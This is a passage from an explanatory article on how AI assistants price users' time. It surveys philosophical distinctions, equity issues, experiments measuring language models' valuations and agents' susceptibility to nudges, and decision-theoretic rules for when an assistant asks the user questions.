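Villiger divides decisions into easy, hard and transformative choices. In an easy choice, a person could in principle rank all the options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An assistant can find more options, estimate the chance of a missed connection and do the arithmetic. It can also shorten the search, since it is rational to stop looking once the likely benefit of searching further is not worth the time and effort. The flight example is an easy choice for most travelers, even if they need a moment to decide what three hours are worth to them.

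Predicting what a user prefers gets harder as the options become less alike. Villiger notes that a choice between two movies is easier to predict than one between watching a movie and cleaning the bathroom, because there are fewer past choices of the second kind to learn from. Predictions can also change preferences. A system that keeps recommending one type of movie may teach a viewer to like it, and an assistant that always books direct flights could make a traveler less patient with connections.

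Villiger reserves the term "hard choice" mainly for options on a par. According to Chang, a person facing such options can commit to one by making one of its features their own reason for choosing it, or drift into one without endorsing anything about it. The user with two job offers might commit to the job with shorter hours because they want to be a parent who is home for dinner. An assistant can prompt the user to find such a reason, or suggest one that the user adopts. But Villiger argues that a user who simply accepts the assistant's verdict has not committed to anything.

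An assistant can't reliably tell from past choices that a user's options were on a par. Someone who commits to tennis over soccer will keep choosing tennis, as would someone who had preferred it all along, while someone who drifts may alternate between the two as if indifferent. If the user turns down the extra $12,000 because of their children, an assistant could still infer that they value an hour at $40 or more and start booking direct flights. Villiger proposes that assistants flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither clearly outweighs the other, and the user's behavior has several equally good explanations.

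A transformative choice, such as becoming a parent, involves an experience that a person can't evaluate before having it and that may change what they value. An assistant could estimate the hours of childcare and the lost earnings, but multiplying the hours by the user's present rate would ignore what those hours would be like and how the user might come to see them. In Villiger's view, an assistant can't learn this from other parents' reports, because there is no common scale for comparing one person's utility with another's. Personal data isn't enough either, because the assistant would need a generalization from other people to interpret it. For example, to use the fact that someone watches many baby videos, it might rely on the generalization that people who watch more of them value parenthood more.

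Villiger assumes that the assistant draws correct conclusions from the available data, so a more capable model would face the same limits. The conclusion that AI can't make such choices rational may still be too strong. A person who has to decide anyway could reasonably give some weight to how similar people felt afterwards, as several philosophers have proposed. But even an accurate forecast would not settle how to weigh the user's present values against those they would have as a parent.

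### Whose hour counts for more

Even where an hour has a clear price, that price depends partly on what a person can afford. Suppose a free hour would give each of two people 60 units of utility. An extra dollar would give the poorer person 3 units and the richer person, who needs it less, 1 unit. The poorer person would then pay up to $20 for the hour and the richer person up to $60, even though the hour benefits them equally.

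This matters when a public body decides whose time to save. Suppose a city can afford to speed up only one of two bus routes. Speeding up the first would save 1,000 hours for riders who would pay $60 to save an hour, and speeding up the second would save 2,000 hours for riders who would pay $20.

| | Richer riders' route | Poorer riders' route |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total willingness to pay | $60,000 | $40,000 |
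| Total gain in utility | 60,000 units | 120,000 units |

Ranking the routes by willingness to pay favors the richer riders' route, even though improving the other one does twice as much good. Using one value for everyone, like the official U.S. value for local personal travel, would favor the poorer riders' route. Linking the value of time to wages can produce even more extreme results. *The "Stock of Time" Method*, a paper on health economics, notes that one more hour of leisure might be worth nothing to someone who does not work. That may be true of a person with plenty of free time, but someone who cares for a relative all day can have very little free time despite earning no wage.

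An hour may not do everyone equal good. Gautham, Hetschko and Howley (2024), in *Not all leisure is created equal*, found that Americans in poorer families had more leisure time but spent it on less pleasurable activities and reported being less happy during it. This could mean that saving them an hour does less good, or that they lack the money to enjoy it. But *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* reports a field experiment that gave time-saving vouchers to working poor people. It found preliminary signs that they benefited from less unpaid work, fewer disliked tasks and more time for activities such as paid work or socializing.

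The case for individual values is stronger when the people who save time also pay for it. If the city funded the faster route by charging its poorer riders $30 for each hour saved, the plan would pass at a uniform value of $40 an hour. But those riders value an hour at only $20, so they would lose $10 for each hour saved and be better off with a slower bus and a lower fare.

Suppose two people are paying for their own flights, and the direct flight is worth the extra $120 only to someone who values an hour at more than $40. The poorer person, at $20 an hour, should take the connection, and the richer person, at $60, should fly direct. An hour does both of them equal good, but spending the $120 lowers the poorer person's utility three times as much. An assistant that valued everyone's hour at $60 for the sake of equality would make the poorer user worse off.

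An assistant that follows a user's own priorities can still serve them badly. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age, gender, or income?* found that buying time was more strongly linked to well-being among people who said they valued money over time than among those who valued time more. The researchers call this finding tentative, and it doesn't show that the purchases caused the difference. The finding might justify mentioning a faster flight to a user who asked for the cheapest one, but it would hardly justify booking the faster flight for them.

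Some decisions by a company's assistant are closer to public spending. If an airline cancels a flight and has one seat left on the next, giving it to one passenger makes the others wait longer. An assistant that gave the seat to whoever would pay most to arrive earlier would tend to favor the rich, whereas one that gave it to the passenger facing the longest delay would count everyone's hours equally. A company faces the same choice when it decides how long different customers should wait for help.

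An assistant may also guess a user's rate from their income, neighborhood or country, but this gives the average for a group rather than the user's own value. The assistant would then choose the connecting flight for a low-paid user who would spend $150 to get home before their child's bedtime, because other people with similar incomes usually prefer the cheaper option.

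## What prices language models put on users' time

An assistant given only a user's country can do little better than use a group average. He and colleagues tested five models in that position. They told each model to act for a user in one of 193 countries who had just arrived at an appointment they had already paid for. The user could get part of the price back by waiting an hour. They had no other plans that day and could wait in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The model had to accept or decline the refund without consulting the user.

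### An hour's wait in 193 countries

The researchers varied the refund in 49 evenly spaced amounts from $1 to $25 and made each offer five times. For each country, they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability that the model accepts a refund of *r* dollars:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *br*))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *a* and *b* that best match the model's answers. The probability of acceptance is one half when *a* + *br* = 0, so the model becomes more likely to accept than refuse when the refund rises above −*a*/*b*. If *a* is −6 and *b* is 0.5, for example, this threshold is $12, and the model would accept $10 about 27% of the time and $14 about 73%.

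The threshold is the model's estimate of the user's willingness to accept. The model only accepts or declines what the other side offers, so a high threshold doesn't get the user a bigger refund. Suppose the offer is $10. A model with a $15 threshold declines it, which suits a user who values the hour at $20, but a user who values it at $4 misses a gain of $6. A model with a $3 threshold accepts it, which helps the second user but leaves the first $10 worse off.

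The table gives the average threshold on each continent across three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.10 | $20.70 | $15.30 | $15.10 | $16.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.70 | $6.60 | $3.80 | $4.30 | $3.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $2.70 | $6.30 | $3.20 | $2.60 | $1.60 |
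| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $5.50 | $8.80 | $6.50 | $5.60 | $6.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $16.20 | $18.50 | $17.50 | $18.20 | $15.40 |

All five models had their highest average threshold for users in Europe, and four had their lowest for users in Africa. Thresholds differed even more between models than between regions. For African users, Mistral Large 3's threshold was 15 times that of GLM-5.2.

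DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came close to pricing an hour by national income. A country's mean income accounted for 82% of the variation in DeepSeek's thresholds and 84% in GLM's. Both models would give a surgeon and a street vendor in Nairobi the same low threshold, because the prompt contained nothing to tell them apart. For the other three models, mean income accounted for 24% to 39% of the variation.

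The researchers also compared the thresholds with each country's output per person, adjusted for local prices. They fitted a line for each model and counted the countries above it. On average, 24% of South American and 28% of Asian countries were above the line, compared with 65% of countries in Oceania. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 put every South American country below it. Because the line comes from the model's own answers, it shows which regions a model prices low compared with equally productive countries elsewhere, but not what the right price would be.

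Some models' thresholds depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The three prompts described the same situation, so a model with a settled price should have given similar answers to all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 mostly did. Mistral Large 3's average threshold for each continent was between $9 and $18 under two of the wordings, but it hit the $25 maximum for all 193 countries under the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 also hit the maximum for most countries under that wording. GPT-5.4 Mini treated nearly all countries alike under one wording but distinguished between them under the other two. For these three models, the table's averages combine quite different results.

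The researchers recorded every threshold above $25 as $25, so a model with a threshold of $30 for Kenya and $90 for Switzerland would appear to treat the two alike. In a pilot, four of five models accepted most often at $30, which is above that maximum. In the flight example, a model with a recorded threshold of $25 could have an actual threshold above or below the $40 breakeven.

Even the spacing of the offers affected some results. In another pilot, Mistral Large 3's threshold for Afghanistan was $12.30 with 20 evenly spaced offers, $20.80 with 49 and $15.00 with 100.

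Three of the models priced even a European's hour at less than $9, well below the official U.S. value of $27.20 for an hour of waiting on a local trip. The comfortable room and the empty day may explain some of this gap. Model size may also contribute, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini are among the smaller models in their families, and Kireyev's hotel experiment found that a small model can price things very differently from a larger one in the same family.

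### The price of inconvenience

He and colleagues took their method from Cedro and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2025 and then in *Communications of the ACM* in September 2026. That study introduced the term "price of inconvenience" for the payment at which a model accepts a given discomfort on a user's behalf half the time. Its offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000, a much wider range than in the later study.

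The 2025 version tested six models from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact prices probably no longer describe the assistants people use. For an hour's wait before an appointment, the prices ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a factor of 55. The newer results from 193 countries suggest that large differences between models have persisted.

The study also priced a 5-kilometer walk, an hour's wait for food while hungry, and an electric shock at half of the user's pain tolerance. Some of the results make sense together. Five of the six models gave broadly similar prices for the walk, which takes about an hour, and the ordinary wait. Five models also priced the hungry hour above the ordinary one. Other results are harder to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced the hungry hour at €52.47 but the shock at only €4.77, while Mixtral 8x22B accepted less than €0.10 for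 the hungry hour and refused the shock even for €1,000.

Several models also gave answers that no fixed value of time could produce. Most of them sometimes turned down money for waiting zero minutes, and when the researchers asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious. DeepSeek V3 tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 but accepted nearby amounts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1.

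Small changes to the prompt greatly changed the price the model put on an hour's wait. The table shows the effects of asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering, putting the request in the user's own voice, or translating the request.

| Model | Original prompt | Reasoning first | First person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | €1.19 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
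| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 | €4.41 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 | €2.49 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 | €2.93 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 | €6.74 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would usually have accepted an offer of €20 for a user who wrote in English and declined it for one who wrote in Dutch. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were using language as a clue to the cost of living, but the pattern doesn't clearly fit that explanation. Most other changes barely affected Llama 3.3 70B, but the price it put on users' time rose more than a thousandfold in Chinese.

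Written reasoning lowered the price all six models put on users' time. It also reduced or eliminated their refusals of free money and made them less likely to reject round sums. But it made acceptance less predictable near the threshold, and a lower price is an improvement only for users who value their time at less than the original price.

Some models' prices also depended on the type of appointment. Mixtral 8x22B's price was €31.98 before a visit to a doctor and €2.10 before a visit to a lawyer, while Llama 3.3 70B's price was the same for both. An assistant might reasonably set a higher price for delaying a medical appointment. It is harder to justify Gemini 2.0 Flash's switch from accepting an offer to rejecting it because of a single blank space in the prompt.

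### How the models' prices compare with people's

These experiments show that models differ, but a model could still be right on average. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) tested this in *Valuing Time in Silicon* by giving GPT-4o a task from an older survey of American drivers. For each of many combinations of traveler and trip, the model ranked 13 routes 60 times. The routes differed in cost, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. The researchers then estimated the weights the model gave to time and cost, and divided the time weight by the cost weight to get a value of time.

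GPT-4o valued time at an average of $7.92 an hour. The drivers' values, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56. The model also valued time more on business trips than on leisure trips, as people do.

However, GPT-4o responded less to context than people do. When the traveler's wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, its value of time rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. Economists measure this response by income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of time rises when income rises by 1%. GPT-4o's elasticity was below 0.3 in every version of the experiment, lower than in studies of human travelers.

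This could hurt poorer users most. The drivers valued an hour at 14% to 26% of their hourly income, which would be $2.10 to $3.90 for someone who earns $15 an hour. GPT-4o valued an hour at $6.74, so it would buy that person faster routes that cost more than the saved time is worth to them. It also valued an hour 3% to 7% more when the prompt described the traveler as male.

The close match with the drivers' average also depends on the tolls on the listed routes. The original survey used tolls of no more than $6. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same travel times and higher tolls, the model put a higher value on time. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip, the study's regression results imply that GPT-4o valued an hour at about $8 with the original tolls, $28 with tolls based on current express lanes in California,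 and $43 with the highest tolls.

Estimates of how people value their time also rise when the options on offer cost more per hour saved, so the model shares this tendency. It is still a problem for an assistant that is supposed to apply the user's own rate. In the flight example, the assistant would choose the connection at $28 an hour and the direct flight at $43, although nothing about the traveler has changed. A seller might make the $120 upgrade look cheap by adding some very expensive fast flights to the list.

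GPT-4o is also an old model now. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer GPT-5.4 with people, but on how they value years of life rather than hours. Participants read pairs of short life stories and picked the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as household income, age at death and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any of the human results, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

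GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than a second person's choices did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. This is partly because people were inconsistent. When they saw the same pair of stories again about four weeks later, they picked the same one only 74% of the time.

The researchers also calculated how much income a longer life was worth in these choices. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued longevity about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less. Neither gap was statistically significant, because the human estimates were so uncertain. When the model reasoned before answering, it valued longevity about 127% more than people did and avoiding hardship about 75% more, and the longevity gap became significant.

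Reasoning nevertheless made the model slightly better at predicting individual choices, with a correlation of 0.36. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs the model to the most striking features of a story, which helps it predict the choice but not weigh income against years of life. A model can therefore predict most choices well while using the wrong rate. With flights, this error would show mainly in close cases such as the $120 upgrade.

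The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. The model seems to have captured what a typical American prefers, but for the average pair of stories, about 20% of people truly preferred the other one.

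### Choices when nobody has stated a preference

In all these experiments, the model judged a tradeoff described in the prompt. An agent on a shopping website has to find the options itself, and it may never compare them on price and time. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* observed four agents using copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites. In some runs, the agents received a task such as buying headphones but no information about what the user valued.

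In these runs, the agents favoured cheaper products most strongly when choosing headphones. Their average choice was at the 9th percentile of price, meaning about 9% of the available headphones cost less. The average was at the 28th percentile for milk and the 42nd for shoes. When prices gave no clear signal, the agents often relied on ratings. An agent that favoured cheaper flights in the same way would tend to book the connection, and so put a low value on the user's time, but the researchers reported price percentiles only for the three shopping tasks.

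The agents did not always find the lowest price, even when the user wanted it. When the prompt described a frugal user, they consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, although comparable ones without a badge cost less. Badges also shortened the search. When the prompt gave GPT-4o a value to follow, it took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with promotional badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. The two sets of tasks were different, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for task type. An agent asked to find a cheap flight could therefore choose a more expensive one because it is marked as discounted.

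Unlike a discount badge, which can contain information about price, a nudge in the usual sense changes how options appear without changing the options or their payoffs. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a decision task already used with people and compared four kinds of nudge: preselected defaults, suggestions, highlighted information, and nudges designed with a mathematical model of human choice. The language models reacted far more strongly than people did, including to weak cues that only slightly affected people. These cues moved the models sometimes towards better payoffs and sometimes towards worse ones.

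The models also sometimes gave up too much to get information, or failed to use information they already had. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor showing them data on human choices reliably helped. Recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity in some configurations, but they did so inconsistently and needed much more computation.

Strong nudges make it doubtful that a booking reveals any hourly value for the user's time. Suppose an assistant books the direct flight when the website preselects it, and the connecting flight when the website preselects that one. Both bookings fit only a value of exactly $40 an hour, at which the two flights are equally good. It is much more likely that the assistant accepted whichever flight the website's designer had preselected.

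### Choosing one option and pricing another higher

If a developer asks a model what an hour is worth, the answer may not match the model's choices. A 2026 experiment tested for such a mismatch using gambles, with four models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose between two gambles and, in separate sessions, named a selling price for each gamble.

One gamble in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their choices and prices disagreed 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Random variation between sessions can't explain most of this disagreement, because even if the answers from different sessions had matched up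 as favorably as possible, choices and prices would still have disagreed about 27% of the time at the highest settings.

When one gamble was plainly better, the models could compare the two well enough and seldom contradicted themselves. They contradicted themselves mainly when one gamble had better odds and the other had a larger prize. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. One explanation is that naming a price makes people think in dollars and so focus more on the prize.

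Choosing between two flights can involve a similar conflict between money and time. A model could tell a user that their hour is worth $60 and then book the connecting flight, which implies that it is worth $40 or less. The experiment didn't involve time, so it can't show how often this would happen, but it does mean that a developer who wants to know the hourly rate an assistant uses should check its bookings as well as the figure it states.

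### The number of minutes

An assistant that has the right hourly rate for a user's time still needs to know how many hours a task will take. For a flight, a timetable gives this, apart from delays and travel to the airport. Many other tasks, such as filling in a visa form or searching for a better fare, have no timetable, so the assistant has to estimate how long they will take.

Models have been poor at estimating how long tasks take, even for their own work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

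GPT-5 also had trouble judging which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs where the harder-looking task finished sooner, it gave the right answer only twice. Garikaparthi argues that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. A model's speed also depends on the hardware, which the prompt doesn't mention.

The most recent models do better on average. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected forecasts from three agents for 222 tasks, many of them much longer, and compared the forecasts with separate runs that had no time limit.

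| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average overestimate | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | about 3 times | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |

The last two columns differ because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in an average. Fable 5.1's forecasts were 1.3 times too high on average, but a typical forecast was 2.6 times too high or too low. The larger error applies when an assistant bases a decision on a single forecast.

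The agents were much more accurate about the past when they could consult a record. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of how long a finished task had taken was typically off by a factor of only 1.07, but this rose to 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time from the record. An assistant with a clock should therefore be able to tell a user how long they have waited, even if it can't predict how much longer they will wait.

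Both studies timed the agents' own work, so they don't show how well a model estimates how long a task would take its user. In a preliminary test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the estimates depended on who would do the work. Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. An assistant needs to estimate both its own time and the user's when it decides whether to do a job itself or leave it to the user, and an error in either estimate could lead to the wrong decision.

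Misjudging how long a task will take can cost a user as much as misjudging their hourly rate. Suppose a user who values an hour at $60 is waiting for the assistant to book a flight. The assistant could also check two nearby airports, which would take ten minutes and probably cut the fare by $25. Ten minutes of waiting costs this user $10, so the search would leave them $15 better off. If the assistant has the hourly rate right but expects the search to take forty minutes, it puts the cost of waiting at $40 and books without searching, and the user loses the $15.

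The assistant makes the wrong decision if it expects the task to take more than 25 minutes, 2.5 times the true duration. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol overestimates by enough to cause this mistake. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 do not, although many of their individual forecasts could be high enough to cause it.

Multiplying the minutes by four has the same effect as multiplying the hourly rate by four, so the assistant acts as if the user valued an hour at $240. Two errors can also cancel out. If the assistant wrongly valued the user's hour at $15 and still expected the search to take forty minutes, it would correctly estimate the cost at $10 and go ahead. If a developer then corrected the rate to $60 without checking the time estimate, the assistant would skip the search.

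## How an assistant weighs a question against the user's attention

An assistant that doesn't know a user's hourly rate, or how long a job would take them, can ask. But questions take time to read and answer, and they break the user's concentration. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a rule for this. The assistant should estimate what the answer would be worth, and ask only if that is more than the value of the time and concentration the user would lose.

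### When an answer is worth more than the question

The value of information is how much the assistant can expect an answer to improve its decision. To calculate it, the assistant works out how good its best choice would be under each possible answer, averages these values weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of the choice it would make without asking. The attention cost is the time the question takes from the user and the distraction it causes.

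Suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to value an hour at $20 or at $60. Compared with the connection, the direct flight is worth $60 less to the first kind of user and $60 more to the second. On average, the two flights are equally good, so the assistant can't expect to do better by choosing one over the other without asking. If it asks, it can book the connection for a user at $20 and the direct flight for a user at $60. Compared with always booking the connection, the second kind of user gains $60 and the first gains nothing, an average gain of $30. A one-minute question costs the user at $60 $1 of time and the user at $20 about 33 cents, so the assistant should ask.

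If the stakes are 100 times smaller, the choice is between two taxis, one of which costs $1.20 more and arrives 1.8 minutes sooner. The breakeven valuation is still $40 an hour and the assistant is just as unsure of the user's rate, but the answer is now worth only 30 cents on average. Even a user whose time is worth $20 an hour would lose more than that by spending a minute on the question, so the assistant should pick a taxi without asking.

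The assistant therefore can't decide whether to ask based on its confidence alone. If a question costs $1, the assistant booking the flight should ask unless it is more than about 98% sure which rate applies, while the assistant choosing a taxi shouldn't ask even if it has no idea. An assistant also shouldn't ask when no answer could change its decision. For example, if the user's rate is either $15 or $30, the connecting flight is better at either rate, so asking would waste the user's time.

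### The cost of asking depends on the answer

This calculation is circular, because the assistant needs the user's hourly rate to know what a minute of their attention costs. That doesn't matter for the flight, since $30 is far more than the question could cost at either rate, but it does when the answer's value is close to the question's cost. An answer worth 60 cents justifies a one-minute question to a user whose time is worth $20 an hour but not to one whose time is worth $60, so the assistant would have to know the rate to decide whether to ask for it. It can instead compare the 60 cents with the average of the two costs, 67 cents, and not ask. That avoids an endless series of questions about questions, but the decision then rests on a default valuation that may be wrong for this user.

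An assistant can sometimes decide whether to ask a question without knowing how much the user's time is worth. If booking a flight for the wrong date would take the user 40 minutes to fix, a one-minute question saves time on average whenever it has more than a 1 in 40 chance of preventing the mistake. This assumes that a minute spent answering is no worse for the user than a minute spent on the phone to the airline.

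A question that takes ten seconds to answer can take up much more of the user's time if it makes them lose their place in difficult work. It can also delay the task. If an assistant asks about a fare at 9 a.m. and the user sees the message at noon, the fare may no longer be available.

### How people priced interruptions

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked on this problem from the 1990s onwards. In *How Much is Your Time Worth?*, Ross quotes him calling human attention "the scarcest resource in computing." Much of Horvitz's work concerned mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can start an action.

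One example was LookOut, which Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described in 1999. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask first or do nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. To see how this works, let a correct response be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and assume that asking always leads to the correct response but costs 0.2. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment:

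- acting is worth *p*
- doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*
- asking is worth 0.8

The program should act if *p* is above 80%, do nothing if it is below 20%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating and the penalty for asking is 0.4, it should ask only when *p* is between 40% and 60%. LookOut came with default values for these outcomes, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

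Later systems put the cost of an interruption in dollars. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible had people watch videos of themselves at work and mark when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They also said how much they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert, at each level. The software learned to estimate the probability of each level from signs such as typing, calendar entries and nearby conversation, then multiplied each probability by the level's price and added the results to get an expected cost. In an example from *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, a user put the cost at $1 when busy and nothing when free. If the software estimates a 70% chance that this user is busy, the expected cost is 70 cents. Such a price can include lost concentration, which an estimate based on minutes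 leaves out.

The predictions did not transfer well between people. Horvitz and Apacible's models identified the current level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another. When the researchers tested each model on the other person, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than always guessing each person's most common level. Two people are a small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that one model of attention suits everyone.

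*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) applied the full rule to a phone that decided which calls to let through during meetings. The phone could ask beforehand whether the user planned to attend, but did so only if the answer would save more by preventing badly handled calls than the question cost. It based the cost of asking on the user's earlier estimates of what interruptions cost them, which avoided the circularity. The two people who tried the phone spent up to 15 minutes entering these costs and about two hours labeling past meetings. At $20 an hour, that time is worth roughly $45, so the phone would have to prevent 45 one-dollar interruptions to repay it.

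Asking people how busy they are interrupts them. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) tested four ways of timing such questions on 37 Microsoft employees over two weeks.

| When the program asked | Questions a day | Annoyance (1 to 10) | Accuracy after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.35 | 7.4 | 66% |
| When it was unsure | 19.73 | 6.4 | 63% |
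| When the expected benefit exceeded the cost | 16.17 | 6.2 | 71% |
| The same, but setting aside and recalling old answers as circumstances changed | 4.65 | 4.9 | 70% |

The last two versions used the same penalties, so most of the drop in questions came from better use of old answers, and comparatively little came from penalizing demands on the user's attention.

### Letting a language model do the calculation

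*Value of Information* applies the same rule to language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely answers, updates the probabilities for each answer, and works out how much its final choice would improve. It asks the question that would improve the choice most, and stops when no question would improve it by more than a fixed penalty for asking.

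The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a chat between a doctor and a patient, predicting which flight a user would choose, and shopping from an incomplete request. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as many points as a correct animal guess, while the penalty per question was the same. The rule therefore kept the model asking about a diagnosis for several rounds after a simple confidence threshold would have stopped it.

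In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule matched or beat the best alternative, such as asking a set number of questions or stopping at a set level of confidence. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task and to the penalty for asking a question. The rule did worse when that penalty was high, as in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the animal and diagnosis tasks.

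| Cost of a question | Score with the rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If the model's estimates are accurate, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected gain is positive. The negative score in the last row suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

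The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful together. For example, the direct flight might be $60 better for a user who is both in a hurry and staying near its airport, and $60 worse for everyone else. Suppose each condition is true half the time, independently of the other. Learning that one is true raises the chance that the direct flight is better from 25% to 50%, which isn't enough to favor it, so each question on its own is worth nothing. Knowing both answers is worth $15 on average, but an assistant using this method would ask neither question.

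### Limiting the number of questions

A developer can also cap how many questions an assistant asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call such a cap an interruption budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the models averaged 2.84 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

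| Cap | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of the uncapped agents' score, but these percentages make caps look better than they are, because agents that never asked anything already earned much of that score. The last column counts only the points that asking added.

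Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Another language model judged the questions, rating one highly only if the task required the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent could not find it in the conversation or look it up. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average question scored 63.5 without a cap and 69.4 with one. The average rose to 71.7 when the agent also checked each question against a record of what the user had already told it. Without that record, checking made the questions slightly worse for the same amount of attention, which fits Kapoor and Horvitz's finding about old answers.

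Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation that scored higher for demands on the user's attention more tiring 75% of the time. The judged value of the questions was a good guide to how tiring a conversation was, but their length was a poor one. A short, needless question may therefore annoy a user more than a longer one that matters. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they may have judged the burden differently from someone trying to get a refund.

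Users value their attention differently, so instead of choosing one value for everyone, Zhang and colleagues report a breakeven value, much like the $40 an hour for the flights. The questions that uncapped agents asked beyond a three-question cap added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, or roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention is better off with the cap. On a task worth $50, the breakeven value is about $1 a unit.

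Models vary widely around the average. On the telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A cap of one question would keep GPT-6 Astra from fully using its skill. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points, as an example, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one.

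Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information approach, and it did badly. It took slightly more of users' attention than having no cap, and its questions scored only 58.6. Their version measured how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, whereas the original in *Value of Information* measured how much it would improve the final choice. Learning whether a user's time is worth $15 or $30 an hour reveals a lot about them without improving the booking. The original also chose from prepared questions with a fixed set of answers, which makes the estimates easier. Because of these differences, the two results don't necessarily conflict, and the approach may be sound even if models can't yet apply it reliably in open conversation.

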